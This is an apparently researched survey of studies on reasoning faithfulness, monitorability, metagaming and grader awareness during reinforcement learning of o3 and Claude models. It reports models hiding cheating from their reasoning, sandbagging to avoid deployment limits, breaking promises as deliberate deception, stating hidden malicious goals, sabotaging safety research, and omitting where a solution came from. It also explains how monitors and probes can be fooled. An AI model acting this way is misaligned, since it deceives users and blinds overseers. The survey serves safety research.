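Jia and colleagues kept disclosure high by changing the weight update and leaving the reward the same. In ordinary training, every part of the text contributes to the update. They let only the positions in the written reasoning contribute directly, which favors learning that passes through the reasoning over learning that links the prompt straight to the answer. On the mathematics problems, the model was as accurate as one trained normally and followed wrong hints about as often, but its rate of implicit disclosure rose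 to about 90% and stayed there. In the programming experiment, the model still cheated, but the cheating was visible in its reasoning much more often.

Models that work with images can show a similar decline. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness often fell during reinforcement learning, even on unaltered inputs. The researchers measured faithfulness by asking a language model whether the reasoning was consistent with the final answer. When they rewarded only answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning, training collapsed onto shortcuts.

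### Answers that don't need the reasoning

If a model can learn to answer without its written reasoning, outcome rewards do little to make it use that reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on each of 40 kinds of puzzle.

To compute their first measure, causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at each word fragment and make the model answer immediately. They compare the probability of the answer at each cutoff with its probability after the full reasoning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. The score is the average of these divergences. If the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.1 throughout the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 throughout the second, the score is about 0.18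 (using natural logarithms). If the probability is 0.9 throughout, the score is 0 because the reasoning did not change it.

The second measure, sufficiency, removes the stated answer from the reasoning and asks another model to work out the answer from what remains, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

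Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer the same puzzles directly, with no reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, these models did about as well as the ones trained to reason. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an average advantage of 18 points. This is good evidence that the trained models didn't use their written reasoning on tasks where they didn't need it. It isn't evidence of concealment, since a model that answers at once and then writes a sincere but useless explanation would also score low.

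Training a model on a few good examples before reinforcement learning can determine whether causal importance then rises or falls. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the answers left out. Without this preparation, causal importance dropped quickly from about 0.1 to 0.05 during outcome-based training and stayed low. With 64 examples, it rose to about 0.4 under the same kind of training.

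### Rewarding the steps

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual steps of reasoning. Its questions require a model to combine facts from several documents, and the dataset identifies which documents each answer needs. A verifier checks whether that evidence supports each step. If an answer scores above its group's average, only the supported steps get credit; otherwise, only the unsupported steps are penalized.

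Over one run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FaithRL raised the share of supported steps from 51.4% to 82.5%. Two methods that reward only outcomes produced no meaningful improvement on the same data. The comparison favors FaithRL because it measures the property that FaithRL rewards, but some of the gain carried over to mathematics problems outside the training data. On grade-school problems that the models solved correctly, 68.3% of steps were faithful after FaithRL, compared with 52.3% after ordinary GRPO.

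Here "faithful" means supported by the right evidence, so a model could guess the answer first, then write a well-supported argument for it, and every step would pass. The method also needs data in which someone has already marked the relevant evidence.

Other researchers have rewarded a model for depending on its own reasoning, with mixed results. Yu and colleagues added causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward, and training on either one generally raised both without reducing accuracy. Mendi and Bent (2026) found no such benefit in *Why2Speak*. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak in a group conversation. One version earned reward only for correct decisions, while the other also earned a 30% bonus if cutting its reasoning short would have changed a correct decision.

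After 150 iterations, neither version was clearly better than the starting model, and the bonus had not made decisions depend more on the content of the reasoning. When Mendi and Bent repeated the accuracy-only training with different random seeds, the results varied more between seeds than between the two objectives. This is a reason for caution about much of the evidence on faithfulness during training, because an apparent effect of the reward in a single run can be due only to the random seed.

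The bonus was also flawed because a model could earn it by needing some text where the reasoning normally went, whatever the text said. When part of the reasoning was cut off, putting neutral filler of the same length in its place changed even more decisions than leaving it out. This means much of the apparent dependence on the reasoning came from disrupting the expected format.

In the 150-iteration runs, the model could also learn from only about one in every 16 groups of answers, because in the rest every answer earned the same reward. A longer run with more varied answers gave the model roughly five to ten times as much to learn from, but its decisions were no better.

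### When rewards on the reasoning help or hurt

In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) propose a way to predict a reward's effect before training starts. They separate the reward for the output from any reward that depends on the text of the reasoning, then ask whether the same reasoning can score well on both.

- The rewards are aligned if writing the favored text requires the model to do work that improves its answer. Rewarding sound steps in a derivation is an example, and monitorability should improve.
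- The rewards are orthogonal, or unrelated, if the model can earn both while describing its work accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters changes the style but leaves the model free to explain anything, so monitorability should stay the same.
- The rewards conflict if the favored text cannot describe the work that a high-scoring output requires. Monitorability should then fall.

One test asks a model to track a series of coin flips. A conflicting length penalty pushed the model toward abbreviations so short that readers could no longer tell what it was reasoning about. Across this task and a programming task, monitorability fell under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other rewards. Models also had more trouble learning from conflicting rewards. Penalizing suspicious reasoning can likewise reduce misbehavior at first but later lead models to misbehave without revealing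 it in their reasoning.

The framework doesn't explain every decline. A pure outcome reward doesn't score the text of the reasoning, so it creates no conflict of this kind, but Jia and colleagues saw disclosure fall under such a reward. The framework probably fails here because it assumes that the reasoning starts out transparent and that the answer depends on it. On many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles, the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

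A length penalty also lowered monitorability in a much larger model. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reach correct answers with less text. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

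| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores remained high but were still falling when training stopped. The drop was largest on GPQA-Diamond, the test closest to the training questions.

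Anwar and colleagues then reversed part of the loss by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward compares an output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability across all the reasoning for that prompt. If a ten-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2)/10, about 0.14. Reasoning so vague that it could precede any of the outputs gets a reward near zero.

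On GPQA-Diamond, this training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability. The result is encouraging because the reward doesn't specify which misbehavior to look for, but the researchers showed recovery only from the kinds of damage they tested.

### Which disagreements come from definitions

FaithRL's flat curve under outcome rewards is compatible with the early gains in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. FaithRL measures whether evidence supports each step, while the other paper measures whether a monitor can tell that a hint changed the answer. A model's reasoning could reveal the effect of hints more often without its steps being any better supported.

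Causal importance and hint tests can also give conflicting results for the same response. A model might settle on D as soon as it reads the professor's opinion, then write that it is choosing D because the professor did. It would pass the hint test because it named the real influence, but score close to zero on causal importance because cutting off the explanation would not change the answer.

The evidence on length is harder to reconcile. Anwar and colleagues found that pressure to write less reduced monitorability, whereas Xiong and colleagues found that allowing more text during training reduced it, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. Part of the difference comes from how monitorability is defined, since leaving out steps directly lowers a coverage rating but doesn't necessarily hide the influence of a hint. The interventions also differ, because a length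 penalty encourages the model to shorten reasoning that already fits within a limit, while a limit affects only reasoning that would exceed it.

Several differences could explain why Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 when the Anthropic study found 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judges may have applied different standards.

Definitions explain less of the disagreement about mathematics training, where Xiong and colleagues found an early gain and Jia and colleagues found that disclosure fell. Both studies used hints, although Xiong and colleagues' score also improves when the monitor raises fewer false alarms. The starting models may matter more, because Xiong and colleagues' two models had already learned to write long reasoning before the runs, while Jia and colleagues started from an ordinary instruction-trained model.

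## Early and late checkpoints of OpenAI's o3

A model can learn to think about how its answer will be graded, and hint tests would miss this. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for it in checkpoints of the reasoning model o3. As training went on, the model reasoned more about graders, and its willingness to break a promise came to depend heavily on what it believed a grader would reward.

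All the checkpoints come from the capabilities-focused part of o3's reinforcement learning, before OpenAI gave the model any safety training. They therefore show the effect of capabilities training alone, and their rates of misconduct are not those of the released model. OpenAI has not disclosed how many steps or how much compute separate the "early" checkpoint from the "late" one, so outsiders can't compare the length of this run with the others.

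### Reasoning about the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI describes how the model's written reasoning changed. A player of a tabletop game metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Similarly, a model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. In one coding task, the late checkpoint reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer, and whether they would catch its way around the requirements. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model guesses wrong about the grader or doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

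A narrower measure is the share of samples in which the model's output mentions that it seems to be in an alignment test. In scenarios that give a model a reason to deceive, cheat or underperform, this share rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training run, although the training included no such scenarios. It stayed at zero on ordinary capabilities tests. Metagaming in the broader sense, which another model judged from the reasoning, rose on both kinds of test. The model did not get significantly better at distinguishing tests from real use when asked directly, so it had probably become more likely to mention being tested rather than better at recognizing tests.

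Length doesn't explain the whole rise, although a model that writes more has more chances to mention graders. In a scenario called Log Falsification, the model must record readings that exceed a required limit, and it faces penalties if it reports them truthfully. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily in this scenario, while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

The rise also depended on the consequences of the score. In another scenario, the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment, which gives it a reason to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Reasoning about the test increased over the run in this version, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. If the model had just picked up a habit of mentioning tests, such reasoning should have increased in both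 versions.

More reasoning about graders did not always accompany worse behavior. One scenario asks the model to fill in a private survey about upgrades it might receive, then give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The model can falsify the copy. Over the run, it considered more ideas about who might be checking and what they might reward. Its rate of misaligned acts was high from the start and fluctuated without a significant net change.

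### What the transcripts can and can't reveal

One objection to the definition of metagaming is that a model receives only text, and nothing in the text marks where the scenario ends and the outside world begins. If a programmer sets a task and plans to test the result, thinking about those tests may be what the programmer wants. Whether the reasoning lies "outside the story" depends on the intentions of the scenario's author, which the model has to guess.

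In one published transcript, the late checkpoint is shown a question and asked whether the question is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". A model can hardly answer that without reasoning about oversight, so it is unclear what a reply without metagaming would look like.

OpenAI partly answers this objection. Its definition of metagaming excludes cases where the scenario supplies all the information about oversight, and it doesn't treat metagaming as harmful in itself. It presents the transcript as an example of reasoning too complicated to reveal a single motive. The objection is a good reason not to read metagaming as a sign of bad intent, but it does less to explain the trend, because later checkpoints metagamed more often in the same scenarios.

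The transcripts are also hard to interpret because the late checkpoint often considers many theories about what a task is for, and after pages of reasoning, its action could fit several of them. It also uses words such as "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably. Terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly came to mean whatever was assessing it, and the researchers found them only through extensive manual reading.

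### Changing what the model believes

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid relying on the transcripts. A model may do what its developers want because it shares their aims or because it expects the grader to reward it. Its behavior looks the same in both cases whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed too.

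They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from metagaming, because a model can reason about a grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without writing the belief down. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal.

The method has four steps:

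1. The researchers describe two imaginary worlds. In one, the grader prefers a certain behavior and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other world, the preferences are swapped.
2. A language model turns each description into thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers train one copy of a checkpoint on the first world's documents and another copy on the second's, using ordinary next-word prediction.
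4. Both copies do the same task, with a prompt that doesn't mention the preferences, and the researchers compare what they do.

In the coding experiments, each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. The documents describe only what each authority wants. If they had also described AI models obeying the grader, a copy could have imitated those models without aiming to satisfy the grader.

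The documents include a second authority because a model can treat one authority's preference as evidence of what others want. In early trials, the documents gave only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law favored list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and inferred that the leadership must want them too. In the same way, a model might follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Giving the grader and the other authority opposite preferences removes that explanation.

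Let R₁ be how often a behavior occurs in the copy taught that the grader rewards it, and R₂ how often it occurs in the copy taught that the grader rewards the opposite. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

A positive gap means that behavior follows the grader. Log-odds are useful because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points.

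Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B with known training targets: one was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

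They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while being trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The cheating version of GPT-OSS-120B shifted toward the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi K2.5 learned a weaker tendency to cheat, which mildly supports the measure.

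### Keeping a promise

The main honesty experiment uses a coding task that the model can't finish without a restricted file-editing tool. A supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use the tool, so the model can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each rate below comes from about 300 attempts.

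| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, under the first belief and 0.09/0.91, or about 0.1, under the second. The belief therefore changed the odds by a factor of about 68, which has a natural logarithm of 4.2. For the early checkpoint, the factor was about 2.1, which has a natural logarithm of 0.75.

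The two columns show measured honesty falling sharply over training in copies that thought the grader rewarded completion and rising in the others. If the result holds more widely, a single honesty curve for a run like this one could mislead, because its direction would depend on what the model thought the test rewarded.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task succeeds. It considers admitting that it can't finish, then reasons that the grader runs unit tests and would fail that answer. It decides to promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway, which it calls "explicit deception". The researchers selected this transcript as a clear case, so it doesn't show how common such explicit reasoning is.

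Training on the documents had side effects. Before it, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, and the early checkpoint did so far more often than either of its copies. Even the documents about a grader that rewards completion therefore made the early checkpoint more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient, regardless of which authority was described as wanting it. The individual percentages therefore don't reliably show how the unmodified checkpoints behave. The gap between copies is more reliable because both were trained on documents about honesty and task completion, but it would still be distorted if the side effect differed between them.

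The researchers can partly answer the wider worry that this training changes more than the intended belief. The documents never demonstrate a behavior, and the method usually recovered loyalties that the researchers had planted. But they did not compare the original and retrained models on a broad set of unrelated prompts, which would be the most direct check.

The scenario is also artificial, and it closely resembles situations described in the documents. In Log Falsification, too, the grader's supposed preference had little effect on the early checkpoint but a large effect on the late one, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to one test. However, both scenarios force a choice between honesty and success, so we can't infer from them how often o3 would deceive someone who gave it an ordinary task.

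### Quotation marks and loops

A larger experiment tested four evenly spaced checkpoints of the model, using morally neutral choices of coding style. The researchers taught copies of the model that an authority preferred list comprehensions or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that handles errors gracefully or code that stops immediately when an error occurs. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

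The researchers retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, making 144 copies in all. They tested every copy on 14 coding evaluations. Four were the tests already used on the models with known loyalties. The other ten placed a small programming task in an ethically loaded scenario, such as one that tempts the model to disable an oversight monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code. The gap for each pair of authorities on each evaluation is based on about 1,800 responses.

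On average across the 14 evaluations, the model followed the grader more strongly at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The three pairs without the grader serve as controls, because the gaps in those pairs might also have grown if the model had become more responsive to any authority or to the documents in general.

| Pair of authorities | Probability that the gap grew |
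|---|---|
| Grader and users | over 99.9% |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | over 99.9% |
| Grader and European law | over 99.9% |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 62.3% |
| Users and European law | 98.0% |
| OpenAI's leadership and European law | 83.5% |

One gap without the grader probably grew too, with a 98.0% chance of an increase. But these figures don't measure the size of an increase, and the changes in the control pairs were much smaller.

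The trend was clear on short Python problems and the promise scenario, but on a coding task with a moral dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. Among the ten added evaluations, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader had at least a 95% probability of an increase.

The probabilities also account only for the limited number of responses, not for how the results might change if the researchers retrained the copies or OpenAI repeated the original run. Højmark and colleagues trained each copy only once. As a check, they repeated one setting five times on a smaller open model, and the measured rate varied by four to six percentage points. That probably understates the variation, because any two of the repeats shared more than 80% of their documents. The effects in the promise experiment are much larger than this, but some of the small changes in style are not.

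All four checkpoints come from one run of one model. They support an upward trend in that run, but they are too few to show whether the change was gradual or happened suddenly between two checkpoints, or whether it would have continued.

### Other explanations for the rise

Later checkpoints may simply be better at using what they learned from the documents. On the ten added evaluations, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often. Among the longest fifth of responses, the share that mentioned these claims rose from about 1% to 11%.

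Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly. The gaps involving the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pair. This suggests that better recall is not the whole explanation, but the filter removed nearly all the early responses on the ten added evaluations, and the aggregate result is based on seven or eight of the 14 evaluations.

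The researchers also tested several simpler explanations:

- The rise remained when they compared responses of similar length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.
- It remained when they used percentage points instead of log-odds, and when they kept garbled responses that they had first excluded.
- All four checkpoints could state the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, so the early model had learned the facts.
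- The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was similar for every authority.

They have not ruled out that programming brings a "code grader" to mind more readily than it does users or company leaders. They suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely connected to code, but haven't done so. The rise in the ethical scenarios counts somewhat against this explanation, although those scenarios also ask for code.

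On the four original evaluations, the model's reasoning mentioned the grader's supposed preferences far more than anyone else's, and hardly ever mentioned what users or the leadership wanted. The model's behavior depended on its belief about the grader, which fits the definition of reward-seeking. But in most cases there is little sign that it weighed the grader's preferences against its developers' and chose to defy the developers, and it may have thought about the grader without considering the developers at all.

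### When the prompt states the grader's preference

Højmark and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that put the conflicting preferences directly in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints shifted toward the grader's stated preferences, but the late checkpoint was not consistently more responsive than the early one. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the average gap between the grader and users rose from 56 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between the grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48. When they appeared in the instructions that come before the user's message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

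In five other prompt-based tests, the early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the fifth.

The researchers think metagaming made this version of the measurement unreliable, because a model that reads about a conflict between its grader and its developers may recognize that it is being tested and give the answer it predicts the testers want. In one response, the late checkpoint reasons that it might be meant to side with the leadership "even if it reduces grade", and then does so, but such explicit cases were rare. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make it respond less to any preference stated in a prompt.

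This disagreement between the two measures is a reason for caution about the trend. The researchers trust the document method partly because it shows reward-seeking increasing over the run, as they expected. Someone without that expectation would have less reason to favor it, since both methods could detect planted loyalties. There are still good reasons to prefer the document method. Its test prompts contain no stated conflict for the model to recognize, and a search through about 21,000 responses from the o3 copies found none that openly expressed doubt about what the model had learned. But only this method shows the rise in reward-seeking.

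### Learning about graders without much cheating

OpenAI reports that the rate of successful reward hacking it observed stayed very low across all the training environments in this part of the run. This is evidence against the idea that the model became preoccupied with its grader because training had rewarded it for cheating. The researchers also did not find the openly malicious persona that some models adopt after training on narrow kinds of bad behavior. The run is therefore only weak evidence that capabilities training turns models into habitual cheaters.

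The low rate is consistent with the rise in metagaming, because thinking about a grader can improve a model's score without any cheating. A programmer who anticipates hidden tests will handle more unusual inputs and honestly pass more of the tests. OpenAI regards metagaming as useful in many environments, so it expects training to favor it. Højmark and colleagues make a similar argument about reward-seeking: tracking what the grader scores highly is a good strategy under almost any reward.

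This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by training the same model with different graders. It also doesn't rule out that cheating contributed, because even a very low rate of cheating could produce many rewarded cases in a large run, and the researchers could count only the cases they detected.

### From the late checkpoint to the released model

OpenAI then gave the model safety training before releasing it. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3 in two of the scenarios.

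| Scenario | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In Log Falsification, the released model almost never falsified the records and almost never reasoned about being graded. We would expect this whether it had learned to value honesty for its own sake or had learned what such tests reward and stopped writing about it. OpenAI says it can't yet distinguish between these explanations and is working on ways to do so. If the second is right, the drop in metagaming would make the model harder to oversee, because its written reasoning would no longer show what its good behavior depended on.

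In the sandbagging scenario, by contrast, the released model underperformed on purpose more than six times as often as the late checkpoint, and it metagamed in more than half of the samples. Its reasoning suggests that it was at least partly trying to avoid restrictions on its deployment or abilities, and the behavior persisted when researchers varied the scenario in many ways. In a third scenario, where the model might falsely claim to have finished an impossible programming task, metagaming hardly changed, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%.

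These comparisons cover every change between the late checkpoint and release, so they don't isolate the effect of any one part of the later training. The combined effect varied greatly between scenarios, and a developer who checked only for falsified logs would have seen nearly complete success.

Metagaming seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. In samples of more recent traffic, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations with its internal coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The two figures can't be compared because they come from different models and use different units. Both are minimum estimates, since they include only reasoning that a monitor flagged and a person then confirmed.

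The effects of safety training may not last if capabilities training continues afterward. When OpenAI gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, their reasoning about the reward process increased again. The researchers mention this only briefly and have not studied it in depth.

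## Learned cheating and awareness of graders in Claude training

OpenAI saw little successful cheating in the part of o3's training that it studied, so its results couldn't show what happens to a model that regularly earns reward by cheating. Anthropic deliberately tested that case in 2025, and the model that learned to cheat also began to hide malicious goals and sabotage research. Anthropic's 2026 system cards cover the training of released Claude models, in which rewarded cheating was rare. One card reports that unspoken awareness of graders rose during training, while a later card reports a roughly constant rate of spoken awareness.

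### Teaching a model to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on synthetic documents that described the exploits or by putting hints in the prompt. One exploit is to exit the program with a code that signals success before any test can fail. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's production training that they knew were vulnerable to these exploits.

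The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They also tested checkpoints for misbehavior that the training never rewarded, such as cooperating with a fictional attacker. Misbehavior on these tests rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of misbehavior to unrelated kinds "emergent misalignment".

Two of the results bear directly on honesty. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses stated a malicious goal in the reasoning and then gave the user a harmless one. This is closer to lying than most of what training experiments measure, because the model's reasoning contradicts what it tells the user. In another test, the model worked as a coding agent on safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, and tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

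Ordinary safety training, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-style prompts, made the model behave well in conversations but left it misaligned on agentic tasks. Tests limited to conversation would have missed this. Safety training on more varied tasks worked better, and so did preventing the model from cheating.

The most surprising remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt describes cheating as acceptable, for instance because it helps the developers learn about their tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues argue that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behavior. If the prompt allows cheating, doing it no longer implies that the model is the kind of agent that breaks rules. This result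 suggests that the other misconduct came less from the cheating itself than from what cheating meant in context.

The experiment's main artificial elements are the planted knowledge and the choice of vulnerable tasks, which together make cheating far more common than it would be in a run whose developers were trying to prevent it. But the tasks came from real training, the reward came only from passing tests, and nobody trained the model on examples of lying or sabotage. A more capable model might find such exploits without help, and ordinary pretraining text already discusses many of them. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of spread can happen in realistic training, but it doesn't show how often it does.

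Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect outside Anthropic's production training and found a weaker pattern, which they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Misalignment rates were low on every test except one called Frame Colleague. A prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding about permission. The error bars were fairly wide, so this result is a reason to be less confident about inoculation prompting, but it doesn't refute it.

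### Reading awareness from activations

A model can take a grader into account without writing about it. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token. Anthropic mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at one token into a short description in English.

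For each training episode on a coding task, the procedure was as follows:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from the text the model wrote.
2. Use the autoencoder to describe the activations at each one.
3. Have a judge mark the descriptions that refer to a grader.
4. Give Claude those descriptions, the surrounding text and a summary of the episode, and ask whether the episode shows unspoken awareness of a grader.

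Claude also classified the awareness as either "nominal", where the model only registers that a grader exists, or "exploitative", where the model seems to be considering how the grader will interpret its actions. Most cases were nominal.

In one transcript from Anthropic's wider monitoring, the autoencoder's readings differed from what a coding agent wrote. The agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's version history, which the task did not forbid it to consult. It used the solution and justified its choice as ordinary engineering, then gave the user a report that left out where the answer came from. At the point where the agent justified its choice, the autoencoder's reading described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader.

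That description may not be accurate, because autoencoders can invent things. Anthropic treats their output as evidence that the model associates its situation with a concept, but not as proof that it reasons about the concept or acts on it. As a check, the researchers recorded how activations changed when a short prompt about writing code also mentioned a training episode or a grader. They then measured how closely the activations in real episodes pointed in the same direction as this change. The match was closer in episodes where the autoencoder's output had indicated awareness than in similar episodes where it had not.

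This agreement makes it less likely that the whole pattern is an artifact of the autoencoder. It is not conclusive, because both methods could be responding to a related property of the tasks, such as a concern with coding style. A third method, which breaks activations into many separate features, failed to measure grader awareness. The researchers suspect the concept is too complex for the features they had.

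### The rise during training

Anthropic had divided its coding environments by how likely a model was to exploit a language-model grader. Both kinds of awareness were much more common in the high-risk group, and exploitative awareness occurred almost entirely there.

Nominal and exploitative awareness both rose across checkpoints, mainly in the high-risk environments, though the increase was clearer for nominal awareness. A separate monitor, applied only to the model's written reasoning, also showed a rise. It flagged references to guidelines or instructions that the task didn't contain, which might be a sign that the model was imagining a grader's criteria. This monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did, so someone relying on the written reasoning would have seen the trend but badly underestimated how common the awareness was.

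An autoencoder might describe the activations of some checkpoints more accurately than others, and this alone could produce a slope. The monitor's result is also useful because the monitor doesn't use activations, so it wouldn't share that error.

The measurements come from a different version of the model than the released Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that the differences are important enough to change the results, and it isn't confident that the released model followed the same course. Anthropic made no changes to training in direct response to grader awareness, and it never used scores from its activation probes as a reward. Rewarding those scores might have taught the model to fool the probes without making it any less aware of its grader, which would have made the readings less reliable.

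### What the awareness did

To test whether this awareness affected behavior, the researchers suppressed it. They computed how activations differ between a prompt that mentions a grader and one that doesn't, then shifted the model's activations in the opposite direction while it worked on high-risk coding tasks. The shift was small enough to leave the output's general quality almost unchanged.

Three habits became less common:

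- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

The model's reward for behavior also fell, and fell furthest with the adjustment that most specifically targeted the exploitation of a language-model judge. Some of the reward had therefore depended on presenting the work in ways that a grader scores highly. This resembles sycophancy, with the grader in place of the user. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model became more or less honest, because it counted how often the model said it had followed its instructions without checking whether those statements were true.

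The main effects seemed to be on presentation. The researchers did not quantify other effects, but the content of the solutions and the approach to the problem appeared largely unchanged. They also saw no marked increase in misaligned behavior. Such an increase would have meant that the model behaved well only when it had a grader in mind.

Anthropic distinguishes two possible dangers. The first is that behavior that depends on awareness of a grader may not carry over to ordinary use, and the experiment provides some evidence for this. The second is that thinking about graders teaches a model a general willingness to exploit rules, but here the card has no direct evidence either way. Anthropic argues that such a tendency should have shown up in its alignment tests, though a model that recognizes those tests might behave better in them. The researchers suggest, but did not run, a more direct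 experiment that would strengthen a model's awareness of graders and check whether it cheats more.

Grader awareness was low in transcripts of Claude's real use inside Anthropic. The researchers then rewrote some training prompts to resemble that use, with more realistic requests and parts of the software that surrounds the deployed model. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also affect the habits.

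Anthropic concluded that none of this was a cause for concern about the model's alignment, but that excessive awareness of graders could affect how trained behavior carries over to deployment. The low rate in real use suggests that Claude doesn't constantly act as if it were being graded, but it is less reassuring about training because it means the model can tell training from real use.

### Opus 5 and private guesses

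The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes how the model behaved late in training but gives no curve for grader awareness. Anthropic used Claude to summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase, across thousands of environments. The clearest problem was that the model often gave confident answers that its reasoning didn't support.

In one puzzle, the model had to choose which cube could be folded from a flat pattern. In its private reasoning, it wrote that the usual answer to this type of problem is B and that it would go with B. It then told the user that only one option keeps the diagonals consistent at the edges, as if it had checked. An outcome reward would score this the same as a real solution. More rarely, the model gave a different answer from the one it had reached in private. When it estimated how likely a program was to compile, it settled on 0.85 several times,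 then submitted 0.82 without explanation.

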